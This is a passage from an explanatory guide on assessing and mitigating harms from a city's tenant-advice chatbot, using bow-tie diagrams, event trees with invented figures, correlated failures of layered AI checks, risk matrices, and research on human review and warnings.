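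Interviews and complaints are poor ways to find such effects because the people affected can't see them, so the city needs totals. It could launch the chatbot first in a randomly chosen half of its districts and compare how many eligible tenants claim the rebate in each half. Comparing tenants who used the chatbot with those who didn't would be easier but less informative, since people who are comfortable online may be better at claiming money anyway.

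### What the people affected know

All of these methods depend on the assessor knowing what to measure. McElhinney and colleagues argue that AI systems built without the people they affect fail in ways that internal testing doesn't catch. Their examples include misunderstandings in local languages, patterns of exclusion visible only inside a household, and false assumptions about who has papers or is registered. Such errors can drop people from a list while the system seems to be working.

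The city's chatbot might ask a tenant what her tenancy agreement says about notice. Someone who rents a room for cash without a written agreement can't answer, and may conclude that she has no rights. If everyone on the testing team has a written agreement, their 3,000 test questions might not include one that a tenant like her would ask. Talking for ten minutes with a few people who rent this way would probably reveal the problem.

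SAFE AI's work included a consultation in December 2024 in Kakuma, a refugee camp in Kenya. One participant said they took part because "we refugees are the ones affected". The research also found that organisations had sometimes ignored communities' views in past consultations. People with that experience have little reason to take part again, and those who do may say only what they think the organisation wants to hear.

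McElhinney and colleagues respond by distinguishing two ways of involving people. In user-centred design, designers ask for people's opinions and then make the decisions themselves. In co-design, the people affected share in the decisions, including whether to build the system at all and when to stop it. McElhinney and colleagues acknowledge that co-design is very rare in humanitarian work.

The Kakuma exercise was a pilot and did not involve a working AI system. It also relied on the trust that the organisation FilmAid Kenya had earned through years of earlier work in the camp. McElhinney and colleagues did not compare the problems found by consultation with those found by testing, so their claim about what tests miss is based on experience, not measurement. The claim is plausible because testers can only write questions about situations they can imagine.

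Consultation has limits too. People in hiding will not come to a town hall meeting, and a dozen tenants can describe a problem but can't establish how common it is. Asking people about harm can also harm them. Spencer and Masboungi decided against interviewing survivors of violence because they lacked the resources to do it safely.

The city could consult tenants before writing the test questions, turn each concern into something it can measure, and tell the participants what it changed. If it rejects a suggestion, it should write down who decided and why. McElhinney and colleagues add that repeated complaints from a community are a warning sign even when the technical measurements look normal.

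### Judging severity

An assessor with a long list of possible harms has to decide which matter most. The human rights test described by BSR has three parts, whose technical names are easy to mix up. *Scale* is how serious the harm is for the person who suffers it. *Scope* is how many people it affects. *Remediability* is how far a remedy can return the person to the same position as before, or an equivalent one. Here is the test applied to four harms from the city's list, with invented numbers:

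| Harm | How grave | How many people | How far it can be put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong eviction deadline | Very: loss of a home | Up to 76 households a year | Fully at first, hardly at all after a few weeks |
| Rebate left out | Slight for most, serious for the poorest | 5,000 tenants | Almost fully, with back payments |
| Wrong opening hours | Slight | Several hundred callers | Fully, apart from the wasted trip |
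| Closed telephone line | From slight to very | Everyone who relied on it | Partly, and less as advisers leave |

The figure of 76 assumes that 2,000 tenants ask about an eviction deadline each year and that 3.8% get a wrong one, as in the city's test. It is an upper limit because some of those 76 tenants will check the date or object early anyway. With an average of 2.5 people per household, 190 people live in their homes.

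How serious the harm is depends on who receives the wrong answer. A tenant with savings may find another flat within a month, while a tenant with debts and three children may end up in emergency housing. Because an average would describe neither tenant, and the city can't choose who gets the wrong answers, it should judge the harm by what happens to the tenants least able to recover from it.

How much of the harm can be repaired depends on when somebody notices the mistake. The true deadline in the example is day 14. If the city discovers the mistake on day 10, one phone call is enough to fix it. On day 20, the remedy depends on whether the court accepts a late objection, and the tenant may need a lawyer to ask for that. Once the landlord has let the flat to someone else, the tenant can get money at best, which won't return her children to their old school. Under the UN principles, companies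 that can't address every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make impossible to remedy. The harm from a missed eviction deadline meets both conditions.

People may also be unable to obtain a remedy that exists in law. *Logical Lease Litigation* (2025) cites estimates that as many as 90% of American tenants facing eviction go to court without a lawyer and that up to 75% lose. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), which tested 23 chatbot models, concludes that people who rely on chatbots for legal advice have too little protection and too few remedies.

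Most tenants are estimated to lose their cases, so some of those who miss the deadline would have been evicted anyway. The city should therefore not count every late objection as a home lost because of the chatbot. But every tenant who misses the deadline loses a hearing, and with it the chance to win or to negotiate more time.

McElhinney and colleagues use a simpler idea, the "cost of error", which is the human, financial, legal or other cost of a wrong output, placed on a continuum from low to high. Because an AI system will make mistakes, they advise teams to concentrate on when and how it will make them rather than on whether it will. The idea works well for sorting tenants' questions, since a wrong answer about eviction does far more harm than one about opening hours. But it applies only to wrong outputs, so unlike the three-part test, it would leave out the closed telephone line and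 the tenant who misread a correct answer.

BSR explains that under the UN principles, positive effects do not offset a failure to respect human rights, so the chatbot's good answers to 10,000 tenants do not make one wrongful eviction less severe. A city official could reasonably object that the telephone advisers gave out wrong dates too. Ezzell similarly notes that an automated system may or may not do less harm than human decisions. If the advisers made more mistakes, that is a good argument for launching the chatbot, but it should be left out of the description of the harm, because losing a flat is just as bad for a tenant when fewer others lose theirs.

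For the same reason, the register should keep the three judgements separate. If they were averaged into one score, the rebate could score the same as the eviction deadline, because the number of people affected would offset how little each one loses. A short description is more useful to whoever has to act on it: "Tenant loses her home; up to 76 households a year; reversible only if we find the error within 14 days."

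## Combining both sides in one risk estimate

The city now knows how often its safeguards fail and what tenants could lose, but these findings come from separate tests and interviews. The city has to connect them to decide whether a better filter would protect more people than a telephone line. Safety engineers do this with a bow-tie diagram, which shows the routes from causes to harm, and an event tree, which they use to estimate how many people each route will harm.

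### Drawing the bow-tie

A bow-tie diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive measures are placed between the causes and the event, and recovery measures between the event and the consequences. The lines converge on the event and spread out after it, which gives the diagram its shape. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram*, the technique comes from the oil and gas industry.

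For the housing chatbot, the event is a wrong answer reaching a tenant. The harm from cutting telephone staff starts with a different event, so it needs its own bow-tie. Each row below is one bow-tie, read from left to right:

| Causes | Preventive measures | Event | Recovery measures | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An old leaflet is in the guidance; the model makes up a deadline; a tenant leaves out what kind of tenancy she has | Regular checks of the guidance; the filter; the housing officer | **A tenant receives a wrong answer** | The city rings her when it finds the mistake; a lawyer asks the court to accept a late objection | She loses money, a hearing or her home |
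| The city cuts its telephone staff, and some tenants can't use the chatbot | Keeping a few advisers for those tenants | **A tenant who needs advice can't get it** | A tenants' union takes the case; the city backdates missed rent support | He falls into arrears or loses his home |

The Australian Defence Aviation Safety Authority's *Bow Tie Methodology* requires the event in the middle of the diagram to come before the harm, while there is still time to prevent it. If the city put "tenant evicted" in the middle, the diagram would have no place for the phone call that could save her home.

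The authority also says that a failed safeguard is not a cause. The old leaflet causes the wrong answer, while the filter's inability to check dates only lets it through. The authority calls such a weakness a "defeating factor" and attaches it to the measure it weakens. The distinction is helpful because removing the leaflet would not fix the filter, so the next outdated leaflet would also get through.

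A measure must also act on the problem it detects. The authority gives the example of a fire detector, which counts as a control only if something also puts out the fire. Likewise, a weekly list of the chatbot's wrong answers is a recovery measure only if someone rings the tenants who received them.

*The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle risks in AI agents, includes an interview script that a city could use. The interviewer asks the developer to put a risk in the middle and list its causes, then asks what the team has done to prevent each one. The interviewer then repeats the process for the consequences.

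The result is limited by what the participants know. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) warns that bow-ties tend to oversimplify and often record what people already know without producing new knowledge. The city should therefore draw its bow-ties with some of the tenants it consulted.

### Counting along the branches

A bow-tie has no numbers, so the city also needs an event tree, which starts with one event and branches wherever more than one thing could happen next. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace the first large-scale use of event trees to the Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975 to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure.

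The figures in this tree are invented. They cover a year of questions of every kind and assume that the city has improved its safeguards since the test of eviction questions.

```
100,000 conversations
├── 98,000 sound answers
└── 2,000 faulty answers (2%)
    ├── 1,400 stopped by safeguards (70%)
    └── 600 reach a tenant (30%)
        ├── 360 tenants do not act on them (60%)
        └── 240 tenants act on them (40%)
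            ├── 180 corrected in time (75%)
            └── 60 people harmed (25%)
```

To find the number of people harmed, multiply the shares along the path:

100,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 60

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Event Tree Analysis* recommends checking that the numbers at the ends of the branches add up to the starting number. Here, 98,000 + 1,400 + 360 + 180 + 60 = 100,000.

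An event tree has only one starting event, so the staff cuts need a second tree. Suppose 1,000 people a year used to ring the advisers who have left. Of these, 200 find no other help, and 50 of the 200 lose money or a home as a result. None of these 50 received a wrong answer from the chatbot, so they can be added to the 60 harmed by faulty answers, for a total of 110 people a year.

The city is considering two measures. With a better filter, the safeguards would stop 85% of faulty answers instead of 70%. A telephone appeal line, where tenants could get a bad outcome put right, would halve both kinds of harm.

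| | Harmed after a faulty answer | Harmed by staff cuts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measure | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Better filter | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Appeal line | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| Both | 15 | 25 | 40 |

Even a perfect filter would leave 50 people harmed. The better filter alone spares 30 people and the appeal line alone spares 55, but together they spare 70 rather than 85, because the appeal line would have spared some of the people the better filter protects.

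These totals assume that changing one branch does not affect the others, which may be wrong. A better filter might catch the absurd answers but miss the plausible ones, which tenants are more likely to believe. If the share who act on a wrong answer rose from 40% to 60%, the better filter would leave 45 people harmed by faulty answers instead of 30. The assessor therefore has to check at each branch whether the earlier steps have changed who reaches it.

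### Safeguards that fail together

The same problem arises when a service has several safeguards. Suppose the city keeps its original safeguards and adds a language model that checks every answer before it goes out. In tests, this second check also stops 70% of faulty answers. If the two checks fail independently, the second stops 70% of the 600 faulty answers that got past the first, leaving 180. The rest of the tree then gives an estimate of 18 people harmed instead of 60. But if both checks miss the same answers, all 600 still get through and the estimate stays at 60.

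If both checks compare answers with the city's old leaflet, both will approve "30 days", and so will a housing officer who consults it. This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a flood that disables several systems at once. They expect two AI models trained on the same data to have similar limitations, and consider AI that guards other AI especially prone to such failures.

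Most pairs of checks fall somewhere between fully independent and identical. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each checker misses, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of zero means that one checker's mistakes say nothing about the other's. When both miss 30%, the formula becomes 0.09 + 0.21ρ. For the city's 2,000 faulty answers, this gives:

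| Correlation between errors | Faulty answers that pass both checks | People harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 285 | about 29 |
| 0.36 | about 331 | about 33 |
| 1 | 600 | 60 |

The two middle values come from Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, in which pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models judged whether claims were true. The models' written verdicts had an average correlation of 0.25. When the researchers instead read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If the city's checks behaved similarly, the second check would still help, but much less than we would expect from multiplying the two test scores.

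Buying the second model from another company may not solve the problem. In the same experiments, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family, and 8.9% when they came from different families. When the models' internal activity was read in another way, pairs from different families did slightly worse. How often each model was wrong mattered more than its family. The models were judging fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model checks text that another has written.

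Earlier evidence for this comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

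A different type of AI might not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of AI judge, and found that their errors were correlated too. Using one kind to back up the other brought only small gains. The study covered just two decision models, so its results may not apply to others.

The city can avoid guessing the correlation by running both checks on the same faulty answers and counting how many pass both. Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that doesn't require the right answers. Testers give both checkers a claim and its opposite, such as "the deadline is before the 20th" and "the deadline is the 20th or later". If both checkers accept both claims, they have certainly made the same mistake. But if both rely on the old leaflet, they would accept the false claim and reject the true one, and the test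 would miss the error because their answers are consistent.

### Putting ranges on the guesses

Some shares in the tree come from tests, but others are guesses. For example, the city can measure how often the filter misses a faulty answer, but it can hardly know before launch how many mistakes someone will correct in time. Jackson and colleagues point out that the methods from nuclear safety assume engineers can identify most ways of failing in advance. Language models fit this assumption poorly because they work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. A housing chatbot is still hard to model, but it is easier than a general-purpose system because the city knows its purpose and users.

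One response is to use ranges. In this example, the city replaces each figure in the first tree with a low and a high estimate:

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are faulty | 1% | 3% |
| Faulty answers that get past the safeguards | 20% | 40% |
| Recipients who act on them | 20% | 60% |
| Mistakes not corrected in time | 10% | 40% |

Multiplying all the low figures gives four people harmed, and multiplying all the high ones gives 288. Both extremes are unlikely, since every estimate would have to be wrong in the same direction. Touzet and colleagues describe Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. If every value in a range is equally likely and the steps are independent, about nine in ten results fall between 18 and 130 people. The average is still 60, but "probably between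 18 and 130" is a better answer because it shows how uncertain the estimate is.

The ranges also show that the city should investigate the last step next. It is the most uncertain, because its high estimate is four times its low one. Phoning tenants who received wrong answers in a small pilot would therefore narrow the overall estimate more than testing the filter again.

Where there are no data, assessors have to ask people with relevant experience. Touzet and colleagues recommend a formal procedure, such as the Delphi method, in which experts give their estimates separately and revise them after seeing the group's answers. They also recommend a varied panel and training in how to judge probabilities. For the city, the panel should include tenant advisers as well as engineers, since engineers are unlikely to know how often a court accepts a late objection.

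The city can update these estimates as evidence comes in. Suppose the experts guess that 25% of mistakes go uncorrected, and the city gives their guess as much weight as 20 real cases, five of them uncorrected. A pilot then finds 30 mistakes, 12 of them uncorrected. Adding the two sets of cases gives 17 uncorrected out of 50, or 34%, which raises the estimated number of people harmed from 60 to about 82. This is a simple form of Bayesian updating, the standard way to combine an earlier belief with new data.

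Another approach is to avoid exact probabilities. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt the nuclear industry's methods to AI. Jackson and colleagues explain that assessors using their framework place each risk in a band and write down their assumptions and uncertainty. Bands are less likely to give a false impression of precision, which Touzet and colleagues also warn about. But they are less useful for comparing the filter with the appeal line, because quite different results can fall in the same band.

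### Harms that a total can hide

The figure of 110 counts each person once, whether they lost a home or £50. Suppose eight of the 60 people harmed by faulty answers lose their homes and the other 52 lose small sums. A change to the filter prevents 20 of the small losses but lets through two more wrong eviction deadlines, which leave two more households homeless. The total falls from 110 to 92, so the change looks like an improvement even though it increases the most serious harm.

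An average can also hide differences in risk between groups. If 5,000 of the 100,000 conversations are in Somali and 16 of the 60 harmed tenants are Somali speakers, their risk is 0.32% per conversation, compared with less than 0.05% for everyone else. The overall figure of 0.06% describes neither group well, and it would be the same if the harm were spread evenly.

The city should therefore run the tree separately for lost homes and smaller losses, and for any group that the tests suggest is worse served. The severity test also calls for this separation. Someone still has to decide how many small losses would justify a risk to one home, but separating the results makes that decision explicit.

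### Scoring likelihood and impact from 1 to 5

Many organisations use scores instead of a tree. In its toolkit, the UK government has teams score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiply the two. These are the likelihood bands, with two of its many measures of impact:

| Score | Likelihood | Delay in getting a service | Cost to citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under 1 hour | Under £1,000 |
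| 2 | 5% to 20% | 1 to 4 hours | £1,000 to £5,000 |
| 3 | 20% to 50% | 4 to 8 hours | £5,000 to £20,000 |
| 4 | 50% to 80% | 8 to 24 hours | £20,000 to £100,000 |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over 24 hours | Over £100,000 |

The likelihood scale uses percentages but doesn't define what they apply to, such as one conversation or one year of use. In the city's tree, a faulty answer leads to harm in 0.06% of conversations, which gives a likelihood score of 1. But an average of 60 people are harmed each year, so harm to at least one person in a year is almost certain, which gives a likelihood score of 5. If the city gives the harm an impact of 4, the risk score is 4 out of 25 when measured per conversation and 20 when measured per year. A pilot of 1,000 conversations would have about a 45% chance of harming someone, which would give the same chatbot a risk score of 12.

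The scores also barely change when safeguards improve. With the better filter and the appeal line, faulty answers would harm 15 people instead of 60, but the risk would still score 4 per conversation or 20 per year. Even a chatbot that harmed 4,900 people in 100,000 conversations would still score 1 for likelihood per conversation.

Impact has a similar problem. When the chatbot leaves out the rebate, each tenant loses £120 a year, which scores 1, but 5,000 tenants together lose £600,000, which scores 5. The thresholds for time and money also don't match well. If they apply to one person, a 25-hour wait for an answer counts as "catastrophic", but a £50,000 loss does not.

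When a risk has several possible outcomes, the UK government lets teams either take a weighted average of their impacts or use the highest impact. Of the 240 tenants who act on a wrong answer, 180 get it corrected in time, with an impact of perhaps 1, and 60 suffer an impact of 4. If likelihood scores 5, the risk is 8.75 using the weighted average of 1.75, and 20 using the highest impact. The highest impact is the safer choice for harms as serious as losing a home, because including the tenants who escaped harm in an average makes the harm to the others look smaller.

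A team can also lower a score by dividing a risk into smaller ones, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* calls "accident splitting". Suppose there is a 60% chance that the chatbot will reveal a tenant's private details this year. With an impact of 4, this risk scores 16. If the city lists the risk separately for five equal districts, each has about a 17% chance and scores 8. The total risk is unchanged, but a manager who looks only at scores above 10 would no longer see it.

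The ministry still considers such scoring useful for quickly deciding which problems need attention first, and non-specialists can easily understand the results. It advises against using the scores to judge total risk or to compare systems with different numbers of users. The city could keep the UK government's scores for its register if it gave every likelihood a unit, such as "at least one tenant harmed in a year", and listed the expected number of people harmed beside it.

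### Australia's consequence ratings

The Australian government describes consequences mainly in words. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) is for government agencies that plan to use AI. The agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* covers eight kinds of risk, including discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to public trust, at five levels. Two of them, in shortened form, are:

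| Level | Access to government services | Harm to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Brief inconvenience but no real barrier | No real harm |
| Minor | Some people have short-term difficulties | Isolated incidents with mild effects |
| Moderate | A modest number of people have considerable difficulties | Noticeable negative effects |
| Major | Widespread problems, with vulnerable groups worst affected | Significant harm and possibly lasting damage |
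| Severe | Most users affected, with essential services unavailable for long periods | Profound harm to broad sections of the public |

The staff cuts are easier to place here than in the UK toolkit. They fall under access to services, and a rating of "moderate" or "major" would be reasonable because they mainly affect people who can't use the chatbot.

Lost homes are harder to rate. The damage to each tenant may be lasting, which suggests "major", but the highest level describes harm to broad sections of the public. A mistake that led to a single death would be difficult to place at all, because the harm would be isolated but not mild. The table combines how serious a harm is with how many people suffer it, so an assessor should record the two separately before choosing a level.

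The agency's rules for using the ratings are more cautious than the UK government's. In *Inherent risk assessment*, the agency tells assessors to choose the higher rating when they are uncertain or disagree, and to use the highest of the eight ratings as the overall one. A low privacy risk therefore can't offset a high risk of discrimination. One drawback is that one of the eight ratings covers the government's reputation, so possible embarrassment could determine the overall rating even if nobody is likely to be harmed.

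Australian assessors also combine consequence with likelihood, so the choice of unit still matters. The matrix in the agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI* rates a major consequence as a medium risk if it is rare and a high risk if it is almost certain. The chatbot's risk would be medium per conversation and high per year, a less striking difference than 4 versus 20.

The agency has assessors rate the risk before and after they add new measures. The risk that remains afterwards is the residual risk. If the city adopted the better filter and the appeal line, the rating would stay high because harm to at least one tenant in a year would still be almost certain and major. The event trees, however, would show the number of people harmed falling from 110 to 40.

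## Choosing measures that fit the cause and the consequence

A measure protects people only if it acts somewhere on their route to harm, so the assessor has to choose measures for each route. If the city responded to its estimate by buying only whatever lowers the chatbot's error rate most, it would do nothing for a tenant who misread a correct answer or who relied on the telephone line.

### A procedure in five steps

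For each row of the risk register, the assessor takes these steps:

1. Locate the weakest link, meaning the step where a change would prevent the most harm.
2. Ask whether a better output would have prevented the harm.
3. Choose a measure that acts at that point.
4. Test whether the measure works and whether it harms anyone.
5. Record the residual risk and who accepted it.

The severity of a failure can matter more than its frequency in deciding what to fix first. If a filter misses 90% of wrong opening hours and 30% of wrong eviction deadlines, the deadlines still deserve attention first, because missing one does much more harm.

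A better output would have helped the tenant who objected on day 20, so the city should start with the old leaflet. The man without internet access never saw an output, so he needs someone he can phone. The tenant who mistook a conversation for an application received an accurate answer, but ending the page with "You have not applied yet" and a link to the form might have prevented her mistake.

The city can't make every output right, even when a better one would have prevented the harm. Because eviction is grave and hard to reverse, the row needs one measure that reduces wrong deadlines and another that helps tenants who still receive a wrong deadline.

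Listing each measure beside the harm it addresses makes the choice of measures easier to check. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found that 71 of the world's 100 largest companies publicly reported measures against AI risks but rarely linked a measure to a specific risk. Without that link, an outsider can't judge whether a measure is adequate.

### What the frameworks recommend

Assessors can look for ideas in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*, a database of 2,206 measures from 47 frameworks published between 2018 and 2026. The researchers classified each measure by its aim, who should carry it out and when, and which risk it addresses. They warn that the database shows what people have proposed, which may differ from what organisations use or what works.

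An earlier and smaller scan gives an idea of where the frameworks put their effort. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, researchers sorted 831 measures from 13 frameworks into 23 kinds. These were the most common:

| Kind of measure | Number | Share of the 831 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 15% |
| Risk management | 125 | 15% |
| Data governance | 57 | 7% |
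| Monitoring after launch | 50 | 6% |
| Disclosing risks | 44 | 5% |

"User rights and recourse", the kind of measure closest to redress, is not among the five most common kinds, so it can account for at most one measure in 20.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, compared the same 23 kinds with what organisations and authorities reportedly did after real AI incidents, using news articles from three incident databases. They had to add four categories for responses that had none of their own: restricting or withdrawing a system, legal and regulatory action, financial remedies and market restrictions, and denial. These four and two smaller additions made up 37% to 42% of the responses in each database.

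News reports overstate that share because journalists hear about lawsuits more often than about engineers quietly repairing a model. Denial also protects nobody. Still, the comparison suggests that the frameworks are strongest on checking a system and weakest on withdrawing it or making amends, so a city that chose measures in proportion to their popularity would probably end up with several audits and no appeal line.

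### What each measure can and cannot reach

The first four measures below improve or stop outputs, and the other six protect people.

| Measure | Harm it can prevent or repair | Harm it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Better sources | Answers copied from outdated guidance | A correct answer that a tenant misreads |
| Declining to answer | Guesses | Confident errors; tenants with nowhere else to ask |
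| Filter | Faults its designers anticipated | Faults they did not anticipate |
| Narrower scope | A whole class of dangerous answers | Questions the system fails to recognise |
| Notice | Mistaking the chatbot for an adviser | Errors a tenant has no means of checking |
| Time and authority to check | Errors that reach a competent reviewer | Answers the reviewer never sees |
| Human alternative | Exclusion, over-refusal, confusion | Tenants who believe a wrong answer and see no need to ring |
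| Appeal | Bad outcomes that somebody notices | Losses that nobody notices, such as a missed rebate |
| Correction | Wrong answers the city discovers in time | People the city can't identify or contact |
| Compensation | Losses that money can replace | A home, a school place, a hearing |

Improving the sources is usually the cheapest first step. The city can give every page of guidance an owner and an expiry date, and exclude expired pages from the search until their owners renew them. This would have removed the old leaflet, but a model can still misread an up-to-date page.

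A filter can be very simple if the fault is specific. A short program could compare every deadline in an answer with a table that the city's lawyers maintain. If the table is up to date, the program would catch the outdated "30 days" from the old leaflet, but it would miss an answer that leaves the deadline out.

When a chatbot declines to answer, the user has to find help elsewhere. In the earlier comparison of two chatbots, the one that could reply "I don't know" gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and it gave that reply to 20 in every 100 tenants. This is a good trade-off if those tenants can reach an adviser by phone, but if the city has closed the advice line, some of them are worse off than they would have been with the chatbot that guessed.

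Narrowing the scope depends on people in the same way. The city could let the chatbot answer questions about repairs and opening hours and pass every eviction question to an adviser. But a tenant might write "got a letter saying out by end of month" without using the word "eviction", so the city has to test whether the chatbot recognises such messages as eviction questions.

The last three measures in the table are forms of redress, and each depends on information. To appeal, a tenant has to know that a chatbot advised her, that the advice was wrong and where to complain. McElhinney and colleagues advise organisations to tell people before launch what the system does and doesn't do, how to challenge its decisions and who is accountable. They also recommend using channels people already know, since many people won't see a notice on the organisation's own website.

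With correction, the city does the work instead. When someone finds the old leaflet, the city can search its records for every conversation that drew on it and phone the tenants concerned. It can't do this if the chatbot collects no contact details, although collecting none is better for privacy. One compromise is to invite anyone asking about eviction to leave a phone number, and to delete it once the deadline has passed.

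Organisations sometimes fix a product without helping the people it harmed. One incident in Popchanovska and colleagues' data concerns disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app. The recorded responses include an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels, an end to advertising on 3.5 million videos and stricter enforcement of the rules. Apart from the apology, these measures dealt with videos on the platform and offered nothing to children who had already watched them.

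Compensation works best for small, countable losses. If the chatbot left out a rebate, the city can work out who was eligible and pay them without waiting for claims. Money is a poor substitute for a lost flat, so the city should spend more on finding wrong deadlines early than on compensating people later.

For a lonely tenant who talks to a chatbot every evening, the only measure that offers much is the option to reach a person instead, provided that person has time to talk.

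### What a bail study found about human review

Organisations often fill in the "measures" column of a register with some version of "a person checks the output". Government Communications warns against relying on this, but it misreports the study it cites for its most striking evidence, a claim that 90% of human overrides of bail recommendations "introduced more bias rather than reduced it".

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city. Its 90% figure is a share of judges rather than of overrides, and it concerns the accuracy of their predictions rather than their bias.

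Before each decision, the judge saw an algorithm's estimate of how likely the defendant was to miss court or be arrested again, with a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. They overrode about 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain.

A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one because fewer defendants are free to misbehave. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest predicted risk. Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved, so they inferred this from defendants whom other judges had released. The inference is reasonable because the court assigned cases to judges almost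 at random.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than a coin toss. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

Bias may still have played a part. In a survey, the less accurate judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money. But the study does not report what share of overrides made decisions more biased, so an assessor should not quote a figure.

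The result also comes from a particular kind of task, in which judges predicted behaviour and usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report. A housing officer checking a deadline can look up the right answer, so she has a better chance of improving on the machine.

The spread between reviewers does carry over. The best judges had similar backgrounds and about as many years of experience as the rest, although fewer had worked in law enforcement. The city therefore can't assume that its most senior officer is its best reviewer. It has to test its reviewers and count the errors they introduce as well as those they correct. Suppose an officer checks 200 test answers, of which 20 are faulty. She corrects 12 but spoils five that were right, leaving 13 faulty answers. Her review has cut errors by 35%, whereas counting only her corrections would give 60%.

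### Conditions under which review works

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) goes too far in its broader claim that people cannot make AI systems more accurate, since a tenth of the bail judges did. But the reason it gives is sound. Organisations use AI for tasks it does well, so its errors are rare and hard to spot. If 2% of the chatbot's answers are faulty, an officer who reads 50 a day will see about one of them.

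A human check can be a weak safeguard by itself, especially when reviewers have little time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt cases in Los Angeles that the court decided on the papers alone because the defendant never responded. The court used no AI in this process, and its lawyers had about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the debt collector. Of these, 4% had a defect that should have stopped the judgment, 10% awarded too much, and 32% had errors that the collector should have had to correct first.

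The researchers then built an assistant that checks each requirement and highlights the passages in the case file that support its conclusion. In a controlled study of 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest where the reviewer had to search many documents. The students had more time and resources than court staff, so the benefit could be larger in a real court, but nobody has measured it there.

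The highlighted passages are probably important. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while explanations that people could check against evidence reduced the problem. The city could show its officer the paragraph of guidance behind each answer. The officer could then see whether the model had misread the paragraph, but not whether the paragraph was out of date.

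A recommendation can also influence the reviewer more than its designers intend. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews a laboratory experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The two figures measure different things, and advice counts for more when a judge is undecided. If the city's software labels an answer "probably fine", that label may decide the doubtful cases for which the city wanted a human opinion.

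Small details of the review process matter too. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people checking AI suggestions corrected them less often when a correction took extra effort. If the officer can approve an answer with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the city has designed a review that favors approval.

Training the housing officer doesn't help with answers that never reach her. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an exploratory study of one public-service task, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs a system sends to reviewers. Sending her every eviction answer would therefore do more good than training her.

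Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on such controlled studies and for a gap between research and how people oversee AI at work. The city should use the findings to identify what might go wrong with its own review, and then test that review.

### Warnings and disclaimers

A warning costs almost nothing to add, which explains why nearly every chatbot has one. There is much less evidence that warnings work. Government Communications doubts that they do because few people read terms and conditions. This is a good argument against putting a disclaimer on a separate page, but it doesn't show whether a warning beside the answer works.

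A tenant who reads a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" still can't tell the two faulty answers from the 98 sound ones, because the warning appears next to all of them. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people without feedback could not work out from the conversations which chatbot to distrust, and a warning to be careful would not have told them. The warning is also useless to anyone who has no other source to check the answers against.

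A specific instruction gives the tenant something to do. The chatbot could display, "Look at the date printed on your notice. If it is earlier than the date above, go by the notice or ring us today." This works only if the notice is dated and somebody answers the phone, both of which the city can check.

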